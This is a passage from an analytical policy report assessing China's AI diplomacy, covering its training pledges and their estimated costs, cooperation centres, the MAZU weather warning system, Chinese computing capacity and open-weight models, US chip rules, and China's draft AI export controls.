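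More than 80 other countries attended the launch, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. A side event in May 2025 drew more than 70 countries and international organizations, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025). A meeting in May 2026 drew just over 50. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the later ones include organizations and a launch usually attracts more people than a seminar. Interest may not have fallen as much as attendance, but the group doesn't seem to be growing. Delegates at the May 2026 meeting praised the group and hoped it would adopt practical measures, according to *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026), by Fudan University's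 Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

### Ten workshops by the end of 2025

Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's own capacity-building plan at the UN in September 2024. His speech, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (2024), promised ten actions. Most of the plan describes things China is "ready to" do with others. The only promise with both a number and a deadline was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

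China had already held the first workshop with the UN Secretariat in Shanghai, and nearly 40 countries took part. On 20 October 2025 it opened the third at East China Normal University, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). The ministry's own series was therefore seven short of the target of ten, with ten weeks left. Wang did not specify who would hold the courses, which makes the promise easy to keep and hard for outsiders to check. China may still have reached ten by counting courses that other ministries and institutes ran. For example, a South African official attended a 20-day AI course run by a BRICS innovation centre in Xiamen in autumn 2024, according to Asia News Network's *AI offers fresh potential for BRICS cooperation* (2024).

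The October workshop lasted six days and brought together officials and experts from 20 countries. The programme included visits to robotics centres, universities and medical institutions, according to the Shanghai government's *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai* (2025). Ahmed Saleh, an Egyptian foreign ministry official, said that holding three workshops since the UN resolution was "remarkably fast" and that China was "taking real steps".

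China continued to run courses in 2026. In April the science ministry hosted a 15-day programme in Shanghai for 21 people from 12 developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). China Daily's *AI experts from 10 countries attend industrial AI training in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a course on industrial AI began in June with experts from ten countries. The Hangzhou government's *African participants explore digital technology applications in Hangzhou* (2026) describes an August visit during which trainees watched robots make coffee, play chess and harvest fruit. The trainees asked about costs, local adaptation and training.

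These courses took place, and China deserves credit for holding them, but it is harder to tell how much the participants learned. Most of the published praise comes from guests speaking to Chinese media during their stay. China's planning agency also publishes a yearly collection of case studies on AI cooperation, with ten in the 2026 edition according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The agency chooses the cases itself, so it is likely to pick good ones. A useful evaluation would ask the 21 people from the April course, a year later, what they had changed at work.

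### What 5,000 training places would cost

On 17 July 2026, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training and seminar programmes over five years. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives no budget for these places.

The pledge amounts to 1,000 places a year. Xi offered them to developing countries in general, and there are roughly 130 of those, so an equal share would be fewer than eight a year for each country, compared with about 27 if China gave them only to the other 37 founding members of WAICO. Eight trained officials could make a real difference to a small regulator in Lesotho, but they would have little effect beyond their own offices in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people.

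The best guide to the cost is the rules China's science ministry issued in February 2026 for its technical courses for developing countries. The Fujian Department of Science and Technology's *福建省科学技术厅转发科技部国际合作司关于发布2026年度发展中国家技术培训班项目申报指南的通知* (2026) reproduces them in full. Each course must last at least 15 days and have at least 20 trainees, and the rules set a daily rate for most expenses. They tie hotel costs to the limits for Chinese officials' travel, and their table uses a rate of 500 yuan a night.

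| Cost of one trainee on a 15-day course | Yuan |
|---|---|
| Teaching, interpreting, materials and visits, at 360 a day | 5,400 |
| Hotel, at an assumed 500 a night for 15 nights | 7,500 |
| Meals, at 190 a day | 2,850 |
| Pocket money, at 150 a day | 2,250 |
| Insurance, a small gift and two banquets | 750 |
| Chinese staff, one for every ten trainees, at the same rates | 1,875 |
| Management fee, 6% of the costs above except staff | 1,125 |
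| Total | 21,750 |

The total excludes taxes, travel within China and international flights. Trainees on these courses pay for the flights themselves. At the exchange rate in KrASIA's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs*, 21,750 yuan is about $3,200. All 5,000 places would cost 109 million yuan, or $16 million, a little over $3 million a year.

Different assumptions change the figure but not its order of magnitude. If every place were on a six-day workshop like the one in October 2025, the total would fall to about $7 million. If China ran 15-day courses and paid an average of $1,500 for each trainee's flights, it would rise to about $24 million. Online places would cost much less, and Xi did not promise in-person training.

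The central government might pay even less than this. The science ministry ranks the courses it approves and gives 300,000 yuan to each in the top third, 200,000 to each in the middle third and 100,000 to each in the bottom third. A course for 20 people costs 435,000 yuan at the rates in the table, and the host institution has to pay the rest. On that basis, the ministry would contribute about 50 million yuan ($7.4 million) towards 5,000 places, and universities, institutes and companies would pay more than half the cost.

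Some of the places may also come from courses that China would have held anyway. The ministry planned to support at least 100 courses in 2026 under five themes, one of which is AI. If it divided them equally, 20 would be on AI, with at least 400 places in total, two fifths of what Xi promised for a year. The July announcement did not include the number of places China offered before the pledge, so it does not show whether the pledge is new aid.

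In the same speech, Xi valued China's core "smart economy" industries at no less than 1 trillion yuan. The estimated cost of the whole five-year pledge is about 0.01 per cent of that. Other donors have announced far larger sums for related purposes. In September 2024 the State Department and eight American technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with commitments of more than $100 million, partly as models and computing credits. That year the World Bank also approved a programme of up to $2.48 billion for internet access and digital services in eastern and southern Africa.

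Neither is a close match for the Chinese pledge. Companies can overvalue their own products, and a later administration cut much of America's digital diplomacy. The World Bank provides much of its money as loans, and it funds networks as well as skills. Still, the comparison shows that training is a cheap form of leadership. The United States could match Xi's 5,000 places for less than the $50 million ceiling on its cargo-verification project in Panama.

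The low cost also weakens an argument by Chinese scholars. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, argues that the United States and Europe rarely mention capacity building or technology assistance when they discuss AI governance. That is a fair criticism of many Western declarations, as Guey and colleagues' comparison of founding texts suggests, but it is less fair as a description of Western spending.

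### Cooperation centres

Xi also promised to develop AI application centres with six groups of countries: ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the SCO and BRICS. China had already opened centres for two of them. The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (2025) announced the opening of the BRICS centre in January 2025. China has two centres for ASEAN, one in Nanning and another that its industry ministry helped set up in 2026 (SESEC, *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*). Basu also lists a centre with Laos, and a China-Africa centre for digital technology opened in Hangzhou in 2025.

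The word "centre" can refer to anything from a computing complex to an office that is a centre in name only. By the end of August 2025, the Nanning centre had signed 51 projects in China and 16 in ASEAN countries, according to China Daily's *China-ASEAN AI Center secures over 60 projects* (2025). About three quarters of these projects were domestic, and a signed project is only an agreement that may not have been delivered. Construction of the centre was officially launched about three weeks later, on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *China-ASEAN AI application center construction officially launched* (2025).

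Much of the centres' work helps companies sell abroad. The BRICS centre has a committee of enterprises, whose first publication was a guide for AI companies. China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025) quotes the vice-president of a government research academy as saying the guide would help with the "global expansion of AI enterprises". The centre also released an AI agent called Navigator that advises companies on foreign markets, using a database of AI policies, trade-zone rules and taxes in more than 30 countries and regions. A Brazilian company could use Navigator too, but China has many more AI companies looking for foreign customers.

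The Hangzhou centre aims to connect African needs with Chinese companies. Chinascope's *Guangxi Accelerates AI Integration as New Technologies Target ASEAN Markets* describes the model in Guangxi, the province around Nanning, as research in Beijing or Shanghai, integration in Guangxi and "application in ASEAN". In May 2026 an alliance with 55 founding members, including the chip designer Moore Threads and the telecoms company ZTE, set out to expand business with the region. The alliance also wants cooperation on the recognition of standards, according to Chinascope. If ASEAN regulators began to accept Chinese standards, ASEAN countries would be following China's lead on AI governance as well as buying its technology.

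The most useful result so far may be a national AI model for Laos. Developers in Guangxi and Laos built it together and opened it to the Laotian public, according to Seetao, a small infrastructure news site. Lao has relatively few speakers, so a commercial laboratory would have little reason to prioritize it. Figures on how many Laotians use the model and how well it handles Lao would show whether it meets the need for AI in the language.

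There is much less evidence that China has delivered computing power. Wang offered in 2024 to help build AI infrastructure. VietnamPlus' *China–ASEAN AI cooperation centre drives regional tech cooperation* lists large-scale computing capacity as a highlight of the Nanning centre but describes it as still in development. Guangxi also has a platform that sells computing by the token, the small unit of text that AI models process, and its organizers promise low prices. These accounts include no figures for how many chips or hours of computing foreign users have received.

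By contrast, South Africa already lets researchers across southern Africa use its national supercomputing centre (Sharma and Munga, *South-South AI Collaboration*, 2026). At a Shanghai forum in July 2026, a Cambodian researcher still named a shortage of AI infrastructure as one of the main bottlenecks, along with cultural bias in training data. Alibaba Cloud, which sells computing power, co-organized the forum (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!*, 2026).

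### The MAZU weather warnings

China's best example of practical aid is MAZU, a weather warning system it released in July 2025 in response to a UN initiative to protect everyone on Earth with early warnings. Its cloud version gives foreign forecasters Chinese satellite images and forecasts from both an AI model and a conventional model, which calculates how the atmosphere will develop. Weather services can use these forecasts without having a supercomputer. *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (Liu Qiyu, 2026) describes how meteorologists in Papua New Guinea used the platform in April 2026 to follow Tropical Cyclone Maila and project its path, winds and rainfall.

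The full version of Mazu runs inside a country's own weather service. *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026) lists seven countries that use it in daily operations: Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka.

Djibouti, the first of these to receive an upgrade, expects to have it in service by the end of 2026. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026) says the new forecasts have a resolution of 3 kilometres instead of 9. The system forecasts three days ahead and updates every six hours. An AI agent already produces separate forecasts for the anchorages, shipping channels and crane areas of one of the country's ports. Crane operators can receive warnings of sandstorms or strong desert winds directly, and the port can reschedule its work.

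Xi's promise to enable 30 countries to use MAZU within five years is less ambitious than it sounds. *China's Climate Early Warning AI System* (Gong, 2025) reported that 35 countries and regions were already piloting the version for cities in August 2025, and the Shanghai government gave the same figure a year later. If a pilot counts as use, China had met the target before Xi announced it. If only full installations count, China completed seven in the first year and needs 23 more, or fewer than five a year. Even if Xi meant 30 new countries, China would need only six a year.

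The World Meteorological Organization's *AI-powered meteorology supports Early Warnings for All* (2025) reports that the UN agency co-sponsored the forum where China launched its new warning tools. Its involvement suggests that the project has professional standing, but does not replace an evaluation. Weather warnings are unusually easy to evaluate, because anyone with the records can compare them with the storms that followed. Figures from before and after installation on missed storms, false alarms and hours of notice would be much better evidence than the number of countries. If those figures were good, MAZU would be a strong argument for Chinese leadership in this one field.

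### Markets and dependence

Critics argue that China's aid creates customers who cannot easily leave. Basu expects Beijing to keep control over the technology beneath the AI systems it helps to build, and cites allegations that Chinese companies have put back doors for espionage into infrastructure they exported. The training courses also appear to advance China's own interests, since the science ministry's rules list serving the country's overall diplomacy as the first aim and encourage technology companies to run courses themselves. Officials who spend two weeks learning on one company's software will probably find it easier to recommend at home.

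Defenders can reply that recipients get something they lack. Basu accepts that Chinese products are often cheaper and quicker to deploy than Western ones, and that the United States shaped the rules of the internet partly to benefit Western companies. American aid has often served American business too. For decades the United States required much of its food aid to come from American farmers and to travel partly on American ships, but the food still fed people. A government that already depends on American cloud companies may become less dependent overall by adding a Chinese supplier.

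The reply is a good answer to the charge that China is uniquely self-interested, but a weaker answer to the concern about dependence, because a port authority that relies on one foreign system is vulnerable whatever the supplier's motives. The degree of vulnerability depends on the kind of help. An engineer trained in Shanghai would keep the skill if relations with China soured, and could use it on another country's systems. Forecasts from a Chinese cloud platform would stop as soon as China closed the account. Installed equipment would keep working for a while, but its forecasts would probably get worse without updates.

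Recipients can reduce the risk through the terms they negotiate. Sharma and Munga describe LatAm-GPT, a Latin American language model for which more than thirty institutions supply data. The contributors license their data for agreed uses and usually keep ownership. Sharma and Munga also recall that farming methods Brazil developed for its savannah sometimes damaged soil and strained water supplies in Africa, until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. Aid worked better where recipients had enough expertise to adapt it.

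At the July forum in Shanghai, Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who directs a research group at a Senegalese university, called for priority to be given to developing countries' ability to negotiate. China could easily add this to its courses by teaching officials how to compare suppliers, keep control of their data and write contracts they can exit. Chinese companies would lose some of their advantage, so offering such a course would be better evidence that China is willing to accept a disadvantage than another factory visit would be.

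Chinese officials describe MAZU as an international public good. This is nearly true of its cloud forecasts, because Papua New Guinea's use of them does not reduce what is available to Jordan. But China decides who gets an account, so the forecasts are strictly a club good, though access is unusually open. Training places are ordinary aid, since each can go to only one person. The cooperation centres mostly promote exports, with the Lao model as the best exception so far.

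China modestly passes the money test on training and MAZU, because it has delivered services that other countries can use. But spending a few million dollars a year on training is weak evidence that China would bear heavy costs to lead. Providing computing power would be stronger evidence, because it is expensive and China's own companies want it too, but this is where China has delivered the least.

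## Chips, computing power and open-weight models

China looks much weaker in chips than in models. It has probably delivered so little computing power to other countries because it has little to spare. Yet its laboratories build models that come close to the best American ones, and they let anyone download them.

### How much computing power China has

The research group Epoch AI publishes detailed estimates of the world's AI computing power and summarizes many of them in *Geopolitics of AI*. The group converts different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) with the same rated performance.

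| Measure | Epoch AI's estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Where computing power has ended up since 2022 | 72% in the United States, about 10% in China | Customs records and data on domestic production |
| Who owned it at the end of 2025 | Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world total | Purchases of the leading chips, leaving out smuggled ones |
| Output in 2026 | Huawei makes less than 4% as much as Nvidia | Supply of memory and performance of each chip |
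| Large data centres | Huawei's site in Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 | Satellite images, company disclosures and a model of cooling equipment |

Smuggling probably explains part of the difference between the first two rows. Epoch AI used evidence such as indictments and press reports to estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) put the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 12 per cent, close to the estimate from customs records. Neither row includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

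Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to a processor. Epoch AI estimated how many AI chips each source of memory could support, for a total of 1.5 million in 2026. Half of them use a slower kind of memory that China makes in large quantities. About a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The 1.5 million chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's share could stay around 1 per cent through 2028.

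*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese-made AI chips now have more than half of the Chinese market, and that Huawei's domestic competitors Cambricon, Hygon and Alibaba's T-Head are gaining ground. But even twice Huawei's output would be under 8 per cent of Nvidia's.

The government's plans would not close the gap either. China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026). If the ministry is counting in 16-bit arithmetic, as it usually does, that is about 10 million H100-equivalents, less than half the computing capacity Nvidia is producing in 2026 alone.

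China has enough chips for the functions of leadership that need little computing power. Testing a model takes far less than training one, and weather forecasts also take little. But China would find it hard to supply dozens of countries with chips while its own laboratories are short of them.

### How many months behind

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models by giving them the same cybersecurity tasks and checking how much earlier a closed model reached a similar level. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

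On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in rankings by the evaluator Arena. K3 also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking. In August, Chatham House placed K3 third in another ranking, the Vals Index, behind two Claude models.

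Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up. The release dates seem to support him. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 came out only 7 days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5, but warned against taking the benchmark results at face value.

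In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six. Moonshot reported all its scores at maximum effort, which usually means that the model produces much more text per task than its rivals do. Mowshowitz also thought Moonshot relied partly on distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. Distilled models often do better on familiar tests than on new kinds of work.

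*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government testers, placed K3 significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks. TechInformed reported that in one set of 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20. The testers could run only some of their evaluations on K3, so the overall estimate is uncertain.

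The evidence fits a Chinese lag of about six months in mid-2026 better than it fits parity. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, but a few points on a test can represent anything from weeks to many months of progress. The American companies have also made further progress since July. By November, a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5.2, had set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

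A six-month lag makes little difference to a hospital that wants a model to summarize patient records. It matters more for frontier risk, because new dangerous abilities will usually appear first in American laboratories. China would then learn about them from others, or find them later in its own models, when a leader should be warning others.

### What a poor country would need to run Kimi K3

K3 cost 40 per cent less to use than Opus 4.8 at its release, according to Axios. A government can also download the parameters and run the model itself, but it needs enough fast memory to hold all 2.8 trillion of them. Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the memory needed but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

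The table shows the minimum number of chips, based on the 144-gigabyte version of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000 per chip. For comparison, it also shows how many servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips would be needed. Each of these servers has 1.128 terabytes of memory, according to a personal post on Chinese AI hardware at longform.social.

| Bits per parameter | Memory for the parameters | Ascend 950DT chips | Cost of those chips | Eight-chip H200 servers |
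|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 terabytes | 10 | $200,000 | 2 |
| 8 | 2.8 terabytes | 20 | $400,000 | 3 |
| 16 | 5.6 terabytes | 39 | $780,000 | 5 |

These are minimums, since the model also needs memory for each conversation it is handling. The buyer must also pay for the rest of the servers, networking, electricity, cooling and engineers. Even so, a finance ministry in a poor country could probably afford a small installation for its own staff. A public service for millions of people would need many times as many chips.

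It might also struggle to buy them. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes only 320,000 Ascend 950DTs. Hart reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek plans to put 160,000 of them, half the estimated supply, in one new data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Most poor countries would do better with a smaller model. Alibaba's Qwen family includes versions that run on a single chip or even a laptop. Chatham House, citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts Qwen's cumulative downloads at nearly one billion. According to the blogger stephenvantran (2026), developers had made more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing platform Hugging Face by January 2026, more than from Meta's Llama models.

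Download counts are good evidence that developers can get Qwen easily and want to try it, but poor evidence of how many people use it. An automated system may download the same file every time it starts a new server, while a bank that downloads a model once can use it to serve a million customers. The totals also do not show whether the users are in China or abroad. Making a derived model takes more effort than downloading one, but many derived models are compressed copies or abandoned experiments.

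Reports from paying businesses are more persuasive evidence of use than downloads, which tend to overstate it. Fortune (2026) found American start-ups and Fortune 500 companies quietly using Chinese models to control their AI bills. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Revenue understates the use of cheap and free models, however.

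### The rule of 19 November

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could make up for some of their chip shortage by renting computing power abroad. A laboratory in Beijing, for example, could train a model over the internet on Nvidia processors bought by a data centre in Malaysia. On 19 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule to restrict this. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip controls.

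Sellers of advanced chips now need an American licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so companies cannot easily avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. Companies already above it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

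The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are founding members of WAICO. A Brazilian university that wanted Nvidia chips to run Kimi K3 would now need a US licence, while an American cloud company in São Paulo might not. This gives the United States some control over how Brazilians use a Chinese model, even though anyone can download it.

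*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A company's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year. If each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as K3 was, Moonshot would fall about three months further behind on average. Adding this to Mowshowitz's estimate of six months gives about nine months, which is also the upper end of the possible gap given in Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

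The reported expectation is conditional and comes from unnamed people, and Moonshot may keep some access through licences. The Business Times also reported that Moonshot's rival Z.ai had missed a November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation. Z.ai instead released a model a quarter of that size, and says a new design lets the smaller model match those with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better design could make up for part of the lost computing power.

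The longer-term effect depends heavily on enforcement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including abroad. If Washington enforced this rule strictly, stopped smuggling and ended sales of H200 chips to China, the American advantage in 2027 would double from six times to twelve. By 2030 it would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly and five times if it grew quickly. If Trump instead let Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers, the advantage would fall to between three and five times by 2030. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between these two is most likely.

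Opponents of the controls, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, argue that they push China to become self-reliant sooner. One sign of this is that the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter techbuzzchina, examines this claim and others. An entirely domestic chip supply would protect China's laboratories from further American controls. For now, however, China fails the test of material capacity in computing power, because a rival can cut off much of what its best laboratories use.

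### Reach without leverage

Open-weight models give China a presence in countries where it could not supply chips, but very little power over what those countries do. Suppose Kenya built a tax advice service on a downloaded copy of Moonshot's K3 and later rejected a safety standard that China had promoted through WAICO. Moonshot could not recall or switch off the copy, because it would be running on Kenya's own servers. China therefore cannot make access to a released model conditional on obeying its rules, so the model can no longer serve as what Eichengreen calls a carrot.

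A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can cut off a customer at once, as happened to Anthropic's foreign users in June. A chip supplier's control works more slowly, because a government keeps the chips it has but needs permission for the next delivery. Without it, the government's machines fall further behind. The United States has both kinds of leverage, and used its control over chips in November.

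Many users of open-weight models will pay a cloud company to run them, because buying the hardware themselves would cost too much. That company could cut them off, but it does not have to be Chinese, since an American or Brazilian provider can usually host the same model.

China keeps some influence over how foreigners use its models. Moonshot released K3 under its own licence, but would struggle to enforce the terms against a foreign government. Chinese companies could also keep future models closed, and Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed whether to let foreigners download new weights.

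The lack of leverage helps China in one way, because a government that downloads K3 does not have to trust Moonshot or Beijing to keep providing it. That assurance is valuable after the American suspension in June. Releasing the weights also gives away access that a company could have sold, which counts towards the test of bearing costs. But most of the credit belongs to the companies, which paid to train the models and chose to release them.

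Blablová, writing for CEIAS, suggests that China may not need leverage, because norms and standards might spread through infrastructure and models instead of documents. For example, a regulator in Senegal might write its first safety checklist around the Qwen models that local companies already use. Its engineers would learn the methods in Alibaba's manuals, and its next tender might ask for compatible systems.

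Chinese chips could strengthen the effect. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips already run some popular models and are starting to train others. It argues that this could move the centre of AI development from the United States to China. If developers adapted the best free models to Huawei's chips first, a country that chose a Chinese model for its price would also have a reason to buy Chinese chips.

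This form of influence is real but weaker in software than in hardware. Much of the software for running open-weight models works with several model families, so a developer can often replace Qwen with a rival in days. American companies are also releasing more open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5. Chips and data centres are much harder to replace, but China has few to export. Chinese habits are therefore most likely to last where a country adopts Chinese models, training and equipment together. Even then, that country may vote against China or ignore its rules.

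### Who pays for free models

Alicia García Herrero, the Natixis economist, thinks the main weakness of China's open-weight strategy is commercial. When anyone can download and run a model, she argues in CEIAS, nobody can charge a lasting premium for it. Fierce competition among Chinese companies pushes prices down further. These companies could match their American rivals technically but make almost no profit, leaving them without the money to keep competing.

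The figures on revenue and spending support her. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even Alibaba, which can afford to lose money on models, wants a return. The head of its Qwen team, Lin Junyang, believed in open source and left after a clash with the chief executive, who wanted to earn more from AI, according to *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* in the newsletter aiproem.

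Free models can still help companies sell other things. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* describes companies that make money from cloud platforms, project contracts and computing fees. This suits Alibaba, which owns a large cloud business and gains when customers who try Qwen for free later rent servers to run it. Moonshot benefits less because a rival cloud company can host K3 and take much of the income.

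State support could keep such companies in business. Hart reports that $532 billion of investment is planned over five years to meet the 2030 computing target. Cheaper data centres would lower every laboratory's costs. But the money is for infrastructure and does not replace the income a company gives up by releasing its model. Nor would it quickly provide the memory chips that Chinese factories cannot yet make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

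Subsidies are therefore only a partial answer to García Herrero's argument. They could prevent bankruptcies, but Chinese laboratories would still be short of computing power and would depend more on officials who may want them to stop releasing their best models. If Beijing did pay laboratories to keep releasing them, it would be spending substantial sums on something other countries could use, which would be much stronger evidence of leadership than 5,000 training places.

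## China's own export controls and the question of trust

China risked little by promising openness while its models were well behind American ones. By mid-2026 its best models were valuable enough for officials to worry about who might download, buy or misuse them. Keeping the promises now means accepting those risks, so China's conduct since then is a fair test of its credibility.

### The talks in July

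China has made clear promises about sharing technology. It opposed barriers built on technological monopolies in its 2023 Initiative and called for removing technology barriers in its 2025 Action Plan. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi urged governments to encourage open source, collaboration and sharing.

That same month, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (cited in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). Li (2026) wrote in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Trivium China expected the talks to affect how Chinese companies release their weights, and said Beijing was trying to balance aims that included competitiveness and security.

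The reported talks may not lead to a new policy, since governments often consider policies they never adopt. But they suggest that Chinese officials see open models as a policy they can revise, which is a weaker commitment than Xi's speech implied.

### The draft of 16 October

Three months later the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft list of new export controls in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export control catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

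The catalogue sorts technologies into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export all others freely once they have registered the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. Of the 40 additions, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

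The prohibited AI technologies include software that writes and mutates malicious code on its own. They also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents used in critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Few foreign customers could reasonably expect to buy these technologies.

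The restricted group affects more of them. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, reports the thresholds in the draft's annex. A model's core technology is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A model can also fall under the export controls if it was trained on data that China classes as "important". For agents, one condition is the ability to break a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with minimum scores for accuracy and success. Another is the ability to choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90 per cent of the time. Companies increasingly want these abilities for ordinary office work, so the agent rules could reach well beyond military or police software.

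Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Rong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it still meets the criteria for control because of its ranking. The controls would therefore apply to the Chinese models that foreigners most want, unless an exemption covers them.

### What foreigners could still get

The exemptions are broad. In answers to reporters, the commerce ministry explained that the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Using a model over the internet does not move the technology, since the customer sees only the model's answers. The table applies this explanation to a model above one of the thresholds.

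| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, a programming interface or an online software service | Not controlled |
| As a light version on the user's own device | Not controlled |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Not controlled |
| By downloading weights that a company publishes after the rules take effect | Automatic licence |
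| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| As an unpublished model on the customer's own servers | Ordinary licence |

The ministry expects to issue an automatic licence almost as soon as a company applies. Such licences would also cover Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have chips manufactured there, do joint research with foreign resources or take part in writing international standards.

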